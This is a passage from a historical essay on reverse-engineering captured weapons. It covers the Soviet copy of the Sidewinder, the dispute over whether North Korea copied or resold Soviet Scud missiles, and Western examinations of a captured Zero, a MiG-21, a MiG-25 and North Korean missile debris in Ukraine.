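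The Soviet copy, the K-13, was in service by 1961, between two and three years after the fighting. The Americans had taken 34 months from their first successful firing to full service. The Soviets thus spent about as long on testing and production as the Americans had. The captured missile took the place of a prototype, as the B-29 had, and mainly saved them the work that came before the first successful firing.

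The engineers also learned things they could use in other missiles. Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024) lists the Sidewinder's simplicity, much smaller heat-seeking head and better steering. Their existing missile was suited only to slow targets such as bombers. The Sidewinder's separate modules also impressed them because they made it easier to produce and handle. The joints between modules show where a factory can divide the work, so the engineers could learn something about production from the finished missile. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, later Vympel's chief engineer, remembered the missile as "a university offering a course in missile construction technology".

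Smithsonian Magazine instead credits spies, writing that the Soviets worked from stolen plans and copied the Sidewinder so faithfully that the K-13 had the same part numbers. The plans supposedly came from Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel and Soviet spy who helped negotiate Sweden's purchase of the missile and did pass on information about it. The matching part numbers do not prove that the Soviets had plans, because manufacturers often stamp the numbers on the parts, where a careful copier would find them. The Soviets may well have had both the missile and some papers, as they did with the B-29 and the V-2. If so, the K-13 is weaker evidence of what engineers can learn from hardware alone.

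### Simple weapon or skilled copier?

Both missiles had few parts compared with a bomber and had to work only once, briefly. The copiers also already knew the field. American engineers had decades of experience with autopilots and flying bombs, and the Soviet Union had air-to-air missiles in service and had been working on infrared seekers since the mid-1950s. Any of these could explain the speed.

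The best evidence that the copier's skill mattered comes from China. It had a Sidewinder before the Soviet Union did, but its air force got a Chinese-made version only in the 1970s, about ten years after the Soviet K-13. Even that version was a copy of the K-13. The design was nearly the same in both countries, so its simplicity cannot explain the difference. China had far less of the necessary industry, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity. But China also went through famine, a break with Moscow and the Cultural Revolution in those years, so lack of skill may not have been the only reason.

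It is harder to say how much time the simplicity saved. The K-13 took two to three years to enter service and the far more complicated Tu-4 took three to four, a surprisingly small difference given how much stronger Soviet industry was in 1958 than in 1945. But the Tu-4 took a huge national effort, far more than a missile five inches across required. A simple design may save more labour than time, because a government in a hurry can put more people on a complicated one. The JB-2's simplicity seems to have saved both. Quigg estimates that fewer than a thousand people prepared it for its first tests.

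The two missiles also differed in how much outside equipment they needed. A Sidewinder hangs under a wing and needs little from the aircraft, whereas a radar-guided missile of that period needed complicated electronics on board the fighter. Someone who captured a Sidewinder therefore had almost the whole weapon. The V-1 was probably the simpler machine, but its captors lacked the launcher, where most of the early failures occurred.

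Neither case shows whether copying was quick because the weapon had few parts or because its materials were familiar. The V-1 had few parts and was mostly ordinary steel, so either might explain why it took only three weeks to get an engine running. The claim that the Sidewinder's materials were familiar is mostly guesswork, because McLean's team chose parts that were easy to get in the US Navy, and these may have been harder to find in Moscow.

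## Did North Korea reverse-engineer the Scud missile?

The countries that copied the B-29, the V-1 and the Sidewinder had large arms industries. North Korea had a much weaker one in the early 1980s, yet by 1987 it was exporting a ballistic missile almost identical to the Soviet Scud-B. If its engineers learned to make this missile by taking a few Scud-Bs apart, then a poor country can learn more from captured hardware than the earlier cases suggest. But some rocket engineers doubt that North Korea copied the missile at all, and think it was reselling Soviet-made ones.

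The Scud-B is about 11 metres long, weighs about 6 tonnes and carries a one-tonne warhead some 300 km. The Soviet Union made many thousands of them between the 1960s and about 1987. It supplied them to several other countries, including Egypt, which received roughly 100.

### The standard account

Joseph Bermudez gives the fullest version of the usual story in *A History of Ballistic Missile Development in the DPRK* (1999). He had followed North Korea for almost twenty years and relied partly on interviews with people he could not name. By his account, North Korea's engineers learned to assemble, test and maintain Soviet anti-aircraft and anti-ship missiles in the 1960s. In the 1970s, he writes, China helped them start producing Chinese versions, although they probably still depended on China for critical components. A few North Koreans also had access to the Chinese bureau designing the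 DF-61, a ballistic missile that China cancelled in 1978.

North Korea then turned to Egypt, which supplied a small number of Scud-Bs with launch vehicles and support equipment. Bermudez believes the North Koreans never launched these missiles, but used them as models and for training. By early 1984 they had built their first copies. They launched six in April and September, and three failed. Bermudez assumes that North Korea made only the bodies and fuel tanks of these copies, and that the engines and guidance systems came from original Scuds.

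Factories began making the copy, the Hwasong-5, in small numbers in 1985. By 1987 or 1988 they were probably making eight to ten a month. The Hwasong-6 came next, carried a lighter warhead 500 km, and first flew in June 1990. The Nodong, a much larger missile meant to reach Japan, flew 500 km in May 1993.

Even in this version, the engineers had more than hardware to learn from. China trained some of them and supplied good machine tools, Egypt exchanged blueprints and staff with them, and Iran helped pay for the work.

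The early dates are uncertain. Bermudez puts the Egyptian delivery in 1979 or 1980, while FAS reports that it took place in mid-1976, in return for North Korean help in the 1973 Yom Kippur War. The Arms Control Association's *Can a North Korean ICBM Be Prevented?* gives a range of 1976 to 1981. Jang (2014), a Korean study of how the programme began, shows how weak some of the testimony is. A defector who had been a writer at a North Korean weapons institute said in 1999 that the country produced its first copy in 1981. In 2001 he said that it had brought in a copy in 1981 and made its own first version in 1984. Jang blames the confusion on researchers who did not check such statements properly.

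Depending on the date, the engineers had between three and eight years before the first launch. The Soviets needed nearly two and a half years to fly their copy of the V-2, so three years would be very fast for North Korea, but eight years would not be, especially if the engines came from the original missiles.

### The export trade

Bermudez estimates that North Korea exported 250 missiles and related technology for $580 million between 1987 and 1992. He puts the price of a Hwasong-5 or Hwasong-6 at $1.5 million to $2 million, so the missiles alone would account for $375 million to $500 million. The figures below are also his, except those for Yemen.

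| Buyer | Missile | Number | Date and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Hwasong-5 | 90 to 100 | 1987–88, within a $500 million arms deal |
| United Arab Emirates | Hwasong-5 | 25, possibly fewer | 1989, within a $160 million arms deal |
| Iran | Hwasong-6 | Perhaps 60 | From January 1991 |
| Syria | Hwasong-6 | About 60, with 12 launch vehicles | From April 1991 |
| Iran | Nodong | Unknown | From 1994, whole missiles or components |
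| Pakistan | Nodong | 12 to 25 | Mostly spring 1996 |
| Vietnam | Hwasong-6 | A few | 1998 or 1999 |
| Yemen | Scud type | Several | 2002, aboard the ship *So San* |

Other counts differ somewhat. CSIS's *Hwasong 5*, a page from a Washington research institute, gives Iran about 120 of the first type.

North Korea could have exported missiles it had not made, so its exports do not prove that it could make them. The factories it helped its customers set up leave the same doubt. An American official told the Wisconsin Project, for *Egypt's Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea*, that in Egypt "there are Scud-Bs coming out of the production line". If Egyptian workers were making the parts, North Korea must have known how to teach them, but they may only have been assembling parts from elsewhere. According to the encyclopaedia article *Hwasong 5*, the CIA thought in 1988 that Egypt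 was probably assembling missiles from kits.

### The case that there was nothing to copy

In *The DPRK Missile Show* (2010), Robert Schmucker and Markus Schiller rejected this whole history. They concluded that the Scud-Bs North Korea exported "actually are original Soviet-Russian R-17s" (R-17 is the missile's Soviet name). Schiller joined Schmucker's Munich consulting firm in 2006, so theirs do not count as two independent opinions.

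Schiller developed the argument in a 2012 report for the RAND Corporation, *Characterizing the North Korean nuclear missile threat*, which compared five hypotheses about the programme with the evidence. He found that the one he called "Bluff" fit the evidence best. This hypothesis, as quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2013), holds that North Korea launched old but proven Soviet or Russian missiles to look as capable as possible, and may never have tested one of its own.

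The Soviet Union could have supplied the missiles. It was retiring the Scud-B in the 1980s, kept old weapons in store and needed money. It was selling Scuds to Iraq and refusing them to Iran, so selling through North Korea would have let it profit from both sides. *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program* (Schiller, 2019) cites a report that the Soviets had sent North Korea about 240 Scuds, and that about 100 of these went on to Iran. Bermudez had co-written the 1989 article in which the report appeared, but by 1999 he had come to regard all claims of Soviet involvement in the early programme as wrong.

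One of his reasons was that relations between Moscow and Pyongyang were poor until Kim Il Sung visited Moscow in May 1984, a month after the first launches. That makes a Soviet delivery before those launches unlikely, but it does not rule out large deliveries afterwards, and the missiles launched in April could have come from Egypt.

Schmucker and Schiller also find it odd that Moscow never protested against the copying. This is weak evidence, because relations improved so much after the visit that Moscow had diplomatic reasons to overlook the copying. Their own theory also lacks evidence we would expect to find. Bermudez estimated that North Korea would have made 600 to 1,000 Hwasong-5s and Hwasong-6s by the end of 1999. If most of these were Soviet, hundreds of large missiles crossed the border, and many people must have loaded, shipped and paid for them. The 2010 paper did not name a contract,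 a shipment or a participant. The theory would be easier to believe if there were far fewer missiles than Bermudez estimated.

Schmucker and Schiller even wrote that "reverse engineering is impossible" for missiles, because there was no proven example. The Soviet R-1 and K-13 appear to be counterexamples, although the R-1's builders had help from German engineers and the K-13's may have had stolen plans. Iraq's failure, which they also cite, is better evidence. Iraq received almost a thousand Scuds from the Soviet Union, far more than North Korea got from Egypt, and United Nations inspectors found that it had been unable to reproduce them. It could not make many of the parts and ordered some from Germany. War and sanctions cut its efforts short, but a lack of missiles to study was clearly not why it failed.

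### Six test launches

The main argument against the standard account is that North Korea tested too little. The Germans made about 400 test flights of the V-2, by Schmucker and Schiller's count, and early Soviet and American programmes needed about 100 for each type of missile. Experienced designers still need at least a dozen. North Korea made at most six test flights before it began series production, then perhaps one in 1986 and no more until 1990.

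Copying a finished design should take fewer test flights than developing a new one, because somebody else has already found the design's faults. But Schmucker and Schiller point out that makers also keep launching missiles from the production line to check that workers have not introduced new faults. A copier needs those launches at least as much as the original maker does.

A common reply is that North Korea's customers did the testing. Schmucker and Schiller answer that all the launches in Iran, Syria and Pakistan together would still be too few. They also argue that Pakistan and Syria launched their missiles close to India and Israel, where nobody would risk a missile that might fly the wrong way. This second argument makes sense for the later missiles that those two countries launched, but it is weaker for the Hwasong-5, because Iran fired about 77 of them at Iraqi cities in 52 days in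 1988. A country at war may put up with many failures, and North Korea could have learned from them.

Schiller counts at least 77 successful launches in Iran, which would be impressive for a new factory. But Bermudez lists the 77 by the city they were aimed at, and such a list could easily leave out missiles that failed on the launcher. Iran had received 13 to 23 more missiles than it is known to have fired. Some may have been duds, or Iran may have kept them.

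North Korea may also have had lower standards. Bermudez thinks it accepted poor reliability in the Nodong to get the missile sooner. The United Arab Emirates disliked the quality of its Hwasong-5s and never put them into service. Syria had so much trouble with the Hwasong-6's guidance that it turned to China for replacements or upgrades. These complaints count against the idea that customers were getting proven Soviet missiles, though old missiles from a depot might have disappointed them too.

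The three failures of 1984, if they really happened, would suggest that the North Koreans were launching something they had at least partly made. The 2010 paper mentions only the three successes, and Schiller later called the failures unconfirmed. With the failures included, North Korea succeeded in half of its first six launches, which is about the rate that Schmucker and Schiller describe as normal early in a test programme. Schiller reasons the same way about a later missile, the Musudan. It flew properly only once in nine reported attempts, which he takes as a sign that it may be North Korea's one original design.

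### Missiles that match too well

In 2002 the Spanish navy boarded the *So San*, a North Korean freighter bound for Yemen, in international waters and found several Scuds. Schiller compared photographs of these Scuds with Soviet missiles and saw no difference. The Scuds had Russian lettering, and even the numbers on some engine parts followed the Soviet system, which had carried those numbers over from the older Scud-A. By contrast, when Iraq had parts made abroad, they differed visibly from the originals in colour, shape or material.

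But a careful copier might reproduce markings too, as the K-13's builders may have done with the Sidewinder's part numbers. It would help to know whether the numbers on the *So San*'s missiles identified a kind of part or an individual one. A copier would stamp the same part number on every piece, but different serial numbers that matched a Soviet factory's records would be almost conclusive evidence of Soviet manufacture. Numbers carried over from an earlier missile seem more like part numbers. Even if these missiles were Soviet, that would not show where Iran's had come from fifteen years earlier.

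Schiller's evidence on performance has the same weakness, because a good copy would also match the Soviet original. A drawing that Indian authorities found on another North Korean ship, the *Kuwolsan*, in 1999 gave the engine's thrust as exactly the Soviet figure. The data that Iran published for its missiles also matched the Soviet data, as did a launch that he and Schmucker analysed from a 2006 video. Bermudez, however, gives the Hwasong-5 a range of 320 km, compared with 280 km for the version Egypt had received. A confirmed difference would be good evidence that North Korea had changed the missile, but Schmucker and Schiller say that nobody has confirmed it.

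Schiller also asks where the rest of the equipment came from. A Warsaw Pact brigade with six Scud launchers had more than 300 support vehicles, some with complicated instruments for testing the missiles. He doubts North Korea could have copied them all in a few years, but it may not have needed to. Bermudez writes that the North Koreans made only a small range of support vehicles, and replaced many Soviet components in the launchers with commercial ones, such as Mitsubishi power units. An army that expected less of its missiles could do without some of the test instruments. But this would not explain how the manufacturers knew their missiles were good enough to sell.

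### The Hwasong-6 and the Nodong

The evidence for Soviet or Russian help is much better for the later missiles. Soviet designers tested a version of the Scud with a 500 km range between 1964 and 1967, and American analysts were already calling it the Scud-C. The Hwasong-6 had the same range. Bermudez describes it as a Hwasong-5 with minor changes, mainly a lighter warhead and a lighter body made of special steel imported from the Soviet Union. Schiller describes a more thorough redesign, with rearranged fuel tanks.

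Bermudez's own dates weaken the case for reverse engineering. He says the first Hwasong-6s entered service in 1989, the year before the first test flight. An army is unlikely to field a redesigned missile that has never flown unless it knows that someone else has already tested the design. In that case, North Korean factories could still have built the missile, but from a Soviet design rather than from what they had learned by dismantling a Scud-B.

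The two accounts differ less on the Nodong. Bermudez says that North Korea hired Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese engineers, and that the Russians who helped enlarge the Scud engine had worked at the Makeyev bureau, which designed the Scud. Schiller concludes from several conflicting reports that about ten people from the bureau visited North Korea in 1992. Russian authorities stopped about sixty more from leaving that October. But these trips cannot explain how the missile began, because American intelligence had seen what looked like a Nodong on a launch pad in May 1990. Either earlier visitors went unnoticed, or the North Koreans had got that far by other means.

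Schmucker and Schiller think the Nodong was a forgotten Soviet design from the 1950s or so. They note that one displayed in Iran in 1998 had Russian markings. A Russian textbook, written for a course on rocket production in Iran, also showed a tool for making an engine whose main dimensions matched those of the Nodong's engine. The textbook is good evidence that Russians knew how to make this engine by the 1990s, but they could have learned about it while helping North Korea or Iran, so the textbook doesn't show how old the design is.

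Schiller adds that the Nodong's shape resembles that of the nuclear version of the Scud-B, which is 22 cm longer than the export version. North Korea is not known to have had the nuclear version. He asks why its engineers would enlarge a missile they did not have.

Arms Control Wonk (2009) replied that there was no convincing evidence the Nodong had ever existed in Russia. This objection is serious because Soviet bureaus proposed dozens of missiles they never produced, so one can always suppose that the Nodong was among them, and it is very hard to prove otherwise. Schiller has since called the missile's origin a puzzle. He allows that North Korea may have made the bodies itself and fitted them with Russian engines and guidance systems.

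### Evidence since 2012

In December 2012 North Korea put its first satellite into orbit with its Unha-3 rocket, and South Korea recovered the first stage from the sea. *Markus Schiller's Analysis of North Korea's Unha-3 Launcher*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that the stage burned the same fuel as a Scud and had a cluster of four Nodong engines. According to Schiller, some of the stage's parts came from Britain, Switzerland, the United States and China, and others were Soviet, including pieces taken from dismantled Scuds.

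The Western and Chinese parts prove little, because a country can design its own rocket and still buy components. The Scud pieces are harder to reconcile with the standard account, because a country that had made hundreds of Scuds should have been able to make these parts or have had spares of its own. But stripping old missiles may have been cheaper, since North Korea was building only a few satellite launchers. The debris supports the view that North Korea still relied on Soviet components in 2012, but it does not show who made the four engines.

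In September 2016, North Korea launched three missiles within a minute, and all of them flew about 1,000 km. This was the first public demonstration of the Scud-ER, a larger Scud. Schiller and Schmucker (2016) noted that rumours of such a missile were more than 15 years old, and saw it as part of a massive transfer of Soviet technology in the 1990s. Schiller later found that its proportions, apart from one short section, matched the drawing from the *Kuwolsan*. So the design existed by 1999, but the drawing does not show whether Russians or North Koreans had produced the design.

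The reverse-engineering view still has prominent supporters. Lewis (2024), in *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*, describes a regular pattern in which North Korea imports Russian technology, reverse-engineers it and then extends its capabilities as far as possible. North Korea has also moved well beyond the Scud, testing a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile in April 2023, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Case Study North Korea's Scud Story*. That test and the North Korean missile debris investigators have since collected in Ukraine make it harder to argue that the country cannot build missiles, but they provide little evidence of what it could build in 1985.

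### What would settle it

The two sides disagree more about the engines and guidance systems than about the missile bodies. Bermudez assumes that the first copies used original engines and guidance systems. Schmucker and Schiller accept that North Korea may have made some simpler components under Russian guidance. North Korea could also have begun by assembling imported parts and then replaced them one by one with its own, in which case the Hwasong-5s of 1987 might be quite different inside from those of 1989.

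If Bermudez is right, a poor country managed to copy a Soviet missile designed in the late 1950s, using a few specimens, some foreign training and about twenty years' experience of maintaining and assembling missiles. That would be remarkable, but its engineers would not have learned from the hardware alone. If Schmucker and Schiller are right about the Scud-B, North Korea bought the finished missile, so the case provides no evidence about what engineers can learn from a specimen. On present evidence, the Hwasong-5 should not count as a proven success for copying. The Hwasong-6 and Nodong are even weaker examples, since both sides accept that foreigners contributed to them.

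Soviet records could settle much of this. Factories at Votkinsk and Zlatoust built the Scud-B, and their production and delivery records should show whether hundreds of missiles went to North Korea or left storage with no stated destination. Egyptian files could show how many missiles Egypt sent and when.

Recovered missiles might be even better evidence, because a laboratory could compare their metals, welds and serial numbers with those of Soviet Scuds. The most useful would be the Hwasong-5s that the United Arab Emirates bought in 1989. Bermudez reported that they were still in storage in 1998, unused, while officials discussed how to get rid of them. He also mentioned speculation that the purchase was partly an American intelligence operation to obtain North Korean weapons. If so, some American officials may have known for decades whether North Korea reverse-engineered the Scud.

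## What can be learned from a captured weapon without copying it?

If American officials did obtain the Emirates' Hwasong-5s, they would have wanted to know who had made the missiles, how far they flew and how accurately, but they had no reason to manufacture any. Studying foreign weapons this way is called technical exploitation, and it was routine during the Cold War. The National Security Archive's *From Captured MiGs to Space “Junk”* (2018), a collection of declassified American documents, reports that one small CIA office acquired 1,815 foreign items in two years of the 1950s and had laboratories analyse 922 of them. The armed services acquired another 2,398. Some equipment came from battlefields or defectors, and some from governments that had bought weapons from Moscow before changing sides.

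In a full examination, the examiners recover the weapon, repair it if necessary, operate it, measure what it does, compare the results with earlier estimates, and change their own side's tactics or designs. They often have to skip some of these steps. In the 1950s Denmark gave British and American specialists five days with a Polish MiG-15 that had landed there, and allowed no test flights. After Israel captured Soviet SA-2 anti-aircraft equipment in 1967, American specialists waited months to see it, then found the radar and computer vans too badly damaged to examine.

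### The Akutan Zero

The Zero was the Japanese navy's main fighter, and early in the Pacific war it outclassed most of its opponents. On 4 June 1942 Tadayoshi Koga, aged 19, flew one in a raid on Dutch Harbor, an American base in Alaska's Aleutian Islands. According to Lane's *Debunking the myth* (2011), the aircraft was nearly new and on its first operational flight. Ground fire hit it and the engine lost oil pressure, so Koga headed for Akutan Island, which the Japanese had chosen for emergency landings. He lowered his wheels to land on what looked like a grass field but was a bog (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Captured Zero Fighters Yielded Intelligence for Allies*), and the Zero flipped onto its back, killing him.

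A slightly lost American patrol crew spotted the wrecked Zero on 10 July, according to the U.S. Navy, and a team got it onto a barge on the third salvage visit, on 15 July. Navy mechanics in San Diego then worked around the clock to repair it behind a twelve-foot stockade. According to CAF Utah Wing's *Koga's Zero*, the test pilot Eddie Sanders said he made 24 flights in it between 20 September and 15 October.

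Sanders found that the Zero turned very well at low speed, but above about 200 knots its ailerons (the wing surfaces that roll an aircraft) became so stiff that it rolled slowly, especially to the right. Its engine also cut out when the pilot pushed the nose down sharply. An American pilot with a Zero behind him could therefore dive, gain speed and roll hard to the right. Pilots could exploit these weaknesses without knowing how Mitsubishi made the ailerons and the carburettor, which a copier would have needed to know.

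Invention & Technology's *Koga's Zero* calls this information vital to the American war effort. But Grumman designed the F6F Hellcat, the fighter that later shot down Zeros in large numbers, before the tests began, contrary to a popular story that the design came from their results. According to Data on Automobiles' *The Akutan Zero* (2025), Grumman had a contract for the prototype by 30 June 1941. The decision to fit a more powerful engine came on 26 April 1942, after a Navy pilot had brought combat reports to the company, and the prototype flew on 26 June. The article wrongly places that flight before Koga's crash, but it did come two weeks before anyone found the wreck. The first production Hellcat flew on 4 October, when Sanders had been testing the Zero for only two weeks.

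The claim about tactics is stronger, but American pilots had already begun to cope with the Zero. John Thach, a Navy squadron commander, had devised a manoeuvre in which two fighters repeatedly cross paths, so that an enemy chasing one flies into the other's line of fire. He first used it in combat at Midway, on the day that Koga crashed. The tests probably helped most by explaining why some escapes worked and by teaching new pilots what others had learned in combat. Although the tests had not helped the Hellcat's designers, its pilots could benefit from them because the plane did not enter combat until 1943.

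### The borrowed MiG-21

The Americans had more information in advance about the next weapon they got, a MiG-21. By November 1965, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spying on the MiGs* (2011), they had obtained and translated the 265-page Soviet manual on flying the MiG-21F-13 and using it in combat. In 1966 an Iraqi captain flew a MiG-21 to Israel. The Israelis examined it and then lent it to the United States, whose pilots were encountering MiG-21s over North Vietnam.

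The loan ran from 23 January to 8 April 1968. The tests, code-named Have Doughnut, took place at Groom Lake in Nevada, better known as Area 51. They included 102 flights and 77 flying hours over 40 days of flying, according to the project report quoted in Aviation Archives (2018). The National Archives' *Throw a Nickel on the Grass and Have a Doughnut*, which describes a film of the findings, explains that "doughnut" was pilots' slang for the circular aiming mark in a fighter's gunsight.

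The Americans flew a MiG-21 against an F-4 Phantom to learn how the two compared in combat, which a MiG-21 pilot's manual would not cover. According to The Aviationist's *Declassified documents of MiG fighter jets testing activity at Area 51* (2013), the F-4 accelerated and climbed better, but the MiG could turn more sharply at any given speed, up to its structural limit. The report advised pilots of the F-100, F-105 and F-111 to avoid turning fights. The F-104 could escape a losing fight by accelerating beyond 98% of the speed of sound below 15,000 feet, presumably because the MiG could not keep up there.

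The MiG also had weaknesses that a photograph would not show. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Have Doughnut* reports that its aiming mark slid off the bottom of the windscreen when the pilot tracked a target in a turn of more than three times the force of gravity. The aircraft also lost speed quickly in hard turns. American pilots later trained against MiGs in a programme called Constant Peg. General Merrill McPeak, a former Air Force chief of staff, recalled that the MiG's first turn was "eye-watering". But a pilot who survived that turn and then climbed would soon find the MiG short of energy.

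The Air Force Flight Test Center's *Flight Test Center Examines Soviet MiG-21* reports that the project, which involved 102 flights, "confirmed existing threat data". This confirmation was useful because a pilot has seconds to choose between turning and running, and he is more likely to follow advice that somebody has tested on the real aircraft.

### Belenko's MiG-25

On 6 September 1976 Viktor Belenko, a Soviet air defence pilot, landed a MiG-25 at the civilian airport in Hakodate, Japan, and asked for asylum in the United States. The Soviets had designed the aircraft to intercept the B-70, a very fast, high-flying American bomber that never entered service. Western newspapers had described the MiG as the fastest, highest-flying and longest-ranged fighter in the world.

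Nobody in the West flew Viktor Belenko's aircraft. Japan wanted to limit the damage to its relations with Moscow, and according to the CIA's *Former Soviet Pilot Viktor Belenko's Knee Pad Notebook with Flight Data*, it restricted American access before returning the aircraft in 30 crates. An eleven-man American team began work at Hakodate on 19 September. Its plan for the first five days included measurements, metal samples, X-rays, clay impressions and a sound recording of the engine. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) issued its first report on 24 September, eighteen days after the landing. The report, which is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's declassified file *Japan* (1976), compares the speed limits Belenko reported with the DIA's earlier estimates.

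| Conditions | Belenko's figure | Earlier DIA estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 640 knots (Mach 0.98) | 540 knots (Mach 0.82) |
| Above 57,000 feet, with missiles | Mach 2.83 | Mach 2.80 |
| Above 57,000 feet, without missiles | Mach 3.0 | Mach 3.0 |

The estimates for high altitude were almost exactly right, but the DIA had set the speed limit at sea level 100 knots too low, if Belenko was correct. It had worked out the aerodynamics from photographs of the reconnaissance version in East Germany, but the photographs could not show what the aircraft was made of. The team found that the main structure of the wing and the skin over the fuselage fuel tanks were steel. A steel skin can withstand more air pressure, so the agency thought it probably explained the higher speed in dense air near the ground.

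Steel also made the aircraft heavy. HistoryNet lists its weight as 64,000 pounds with fuel but no weapons, and explains that Soviet industry in the 1960s lacked the tools and experience to work titanium. According to an Associated Press report in another of the library's *Japan* files, Japanese experts said the MiG weighed much more than they had expected.

The radar used vacuum tubes, with no sign of miniaturisation. The Japanese experts thought it too early to call the electronics backward, though newspapers made much of the tubes. More importantly, the DIA found no sign that the radar could pick out a target below it against the ground, and American bombers had by then switched to flying low.

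How much these findings corrected Western estimates depends on whose estimates are meant. Robert Clark, a former CIA officer, said that the aircraft was "substantially less spectacular" than the intelligence estimates had described. But according to a DIA briefing paper written during the examination, the findings generally confirmed earlier American assessments. The aircraft's reputation probably changed most among politicians and the press. The evidence for its corrected range is also weaker than the evidence for what it was made of. The magazine article *Bonanza or Bust?* (1976) gives a maximum range of 1,200 miles, compared with 2,100 for the F-4, but does not explain how the figure was obtained.

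The same article calls Belenko's aircraft a crude early version, citing its rust and clumsily riveted patches. But the DIA, which had inspected the aircraft and is the better authority, dated its manufacture to between December 1975 and March 1976, making it less than a year old. The magazine seems to have mistaken rough workmanship and a fifteen-year-old design for signs of an old aircraft.

### Missile debris in Ukraine

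Examiners can also learn a lot from a weapon that has already exploded. On 2 January 2024, a ballistic missile fired by Russia hit Kharkiv, Ukraine. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined the wreckage to find out who had made the missile.

The investigators who traced a missile used in Ukraine to North Korea relied first on its construction. Conflict Armament Research's *Documenting a North Korean missile in Ukraine* shows that a disc at the front of the rocket motor had 20 evenly spaced bolts, as in an official photograph taken at a North Korean factory, the February 11 plant. A label on a barometer had a handwritten Korean character. Several parts had the mark "112", which might stand for the factory's name or for 2023, year 112 in the North Korean calendar. Both readings point to North Korea, and the second would also give a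 date.

The electronics gave better evidence of when the missile was made. Manufacturers print date codes on many components, and a missile cannot be older than its newest part. From these codes, Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* concludes that the missile was assembled no earlier than March 2023. More than three quarters of the dated components came from 2021 to 2023, according to Reuters' *Debris from North Korean missile in Ukraine could expose procurement networks*. This missile therefore did not come from an old Soviet depot, whatever the truth about North Korea's Scuds.

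The investigators also documented 290 components in the missile and linked them to 26 companies. Babel's *The North Korean missile launched by Russia over Ukraine contained parts* reports that companies registered in the United States had developed and sold 75% of them, European companies 16% and Asian companies 9%. Most of the components were part of the navigation system. ABC News' *Research expert tells UN it has 'irrefutably' established missile debris in Ukraine* reports that the investigators' director later told the UN Security Council that the companies came from eight countries and territories. These figures show whose products were in the missile, but not who supplied them to North Korea, because a chip may change hands several times after its maker sells it.

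Four more missiles followed in July and August 2024. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine* (2024) reports that one of them had a 2024 production mark. The last attack was on 18 August, so that missile was used less than eight months after it was made. Russia was evidently receiving new missiles and not just North Korea's surplus. In *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, written with the same investigators, Hayes (2025) considers this evidence alongside components from Russian and Iranian weapons and asks how governments should change their export controls.

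### Why examining is quicker than copying

All four examinations produced useful results within about three months.

| Specimen | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akutan Zero | Salvage, 15 July 1942 | 24 test flights by 15 October | 3 months |
| MiG-21 | Loan, 23 January 1968 | 102 flights by 8 April | 11 weeks |
| MiG-25 | Landing, 6 September 1976 | First DIA report, 24 September | 18 days |
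| Kharkiv missile | Attack, 2 January 2024 | 290 components documented by February | Under 2 months |

The Soviet Union needed two to three years to put its copy of the Sidewinder into service, even though the missile was small and simple. The table slightly understates how long examination takes, because the Israelis had already had the MiG-21 for over a year and new tactics take time to reach squadrons. But even if each examination time were doubled, examining a weapon would still be much faster than copying it.

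This is mainly because examiners do not need a factory. Sanders did not need to know what tolerance Mitsubishi allowed on an aileron hinge, how it treated the metal or how many parts it scrapped. Tupolev's suppliers were delayed because they lacked this kind of knowledge, but Mitsubishi had already used it to build the aircraft Sanders was flying. His tests required mechanics who could repair a fighter and a pilot who could fly an unfamiliar one, and the Navy had both.

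Examiners can also stop at any point and keep what they have learned, whereas a half-finished copy of a bomber is useless. The Americans learned about the MiG-25's steel and radar even though Japan never let them finish examining the plane. By the end of September, technicians at the second airfield where it was held were working around the clock, but they still had to skip tests that required a laboratory.

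Captors still need some expertise of their own to learn from a weapon. The Americans could compare the MiG-21 with the F-4 only because they had F-4s and pilots who knew them well. Knowledge of manufacturing processes also matters when judging what an enemy's industry can produce. During the Korean War, American analysts took apart two crashed MiG-15s and other Soviet aircraft and reported on manufacturing methods, rubber and plastics as well as performance.

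### What one specimen cannot show

Koga's Zero had lain upside down in a bog for six weeks before the Navy rebuilt it. Sanders had no second Zero to compare it with, so he couldn't tell whether it flew a little slower than others. The same doubt applied to the well-used B-29s in Soviet hands. The MiG-21 was in better condition, having flown only 135 hours when the Americans got it.

The borrowed MiG-21, however, might have been the wrong version to test. By 1969 American intelligence knew of eight or nine versions, the latest with a better radar, and this one was an early day fighter that Moscow had sold to Iraq. Sellers sometimes weaken the versions they export. The choice of version did little harm for the war in Vietnam, because North Vietnam flew the same model, but it made the tests a less reliable guide to what Soviet regiments had. Belenko's MiG-25 was the current production model,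 but he had been on a training flight and carried no missiles.

Examining an aircraft also does not reveal how its owners train their pilots or intend to fight. American interrogators learned these things from the pilot. Belenko's name is blacked out in the Air Force reports from that autumn, which are in a third *Japan* file at the Ford Library, but he is evidently the source. According to the reports, controllers on the ground steered a MiG-25 by data link from just after take-off, leaving the pilot "little more than a passenger", and pilots hardly ever practised finding a target by themselves. The reports also say that the engines went back to the factory after 250 hours, and that the missile's main fuse could not detect a target flying faster than 3,250 km/h.

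None of this was visible in the aircraft. But Belenko was only one pilot, just as this was only one aircraft. He had flown the interceptor operationally for only 30 hours and had not yet finished his combat training on it.

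## Has growing complexity made copying from hardware harder?

The clearest successes in copying are old, such as the Soviet Tu-4, R-1, RD-45 and K-13, which were all in service by 1961. Weapons have become far more complicated since then, and Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that this has made them much harder to copy. They challenge the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's idea of the "advantage of backwardness", which holds that latecomers can catch up cheaply because the leaders have already done the research. Political scientists had mostly assumed that this applied to weapons, and many thought that hacking and global trade had made copying even easier.

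### More parts and less room for error

Gilli and Gilli report that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Each component can be faulty or cause problems in nearby parts. Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady in an interview for The Diplomat that a perfectly made component may corrode because it reacts electrochemically with the part next to it.

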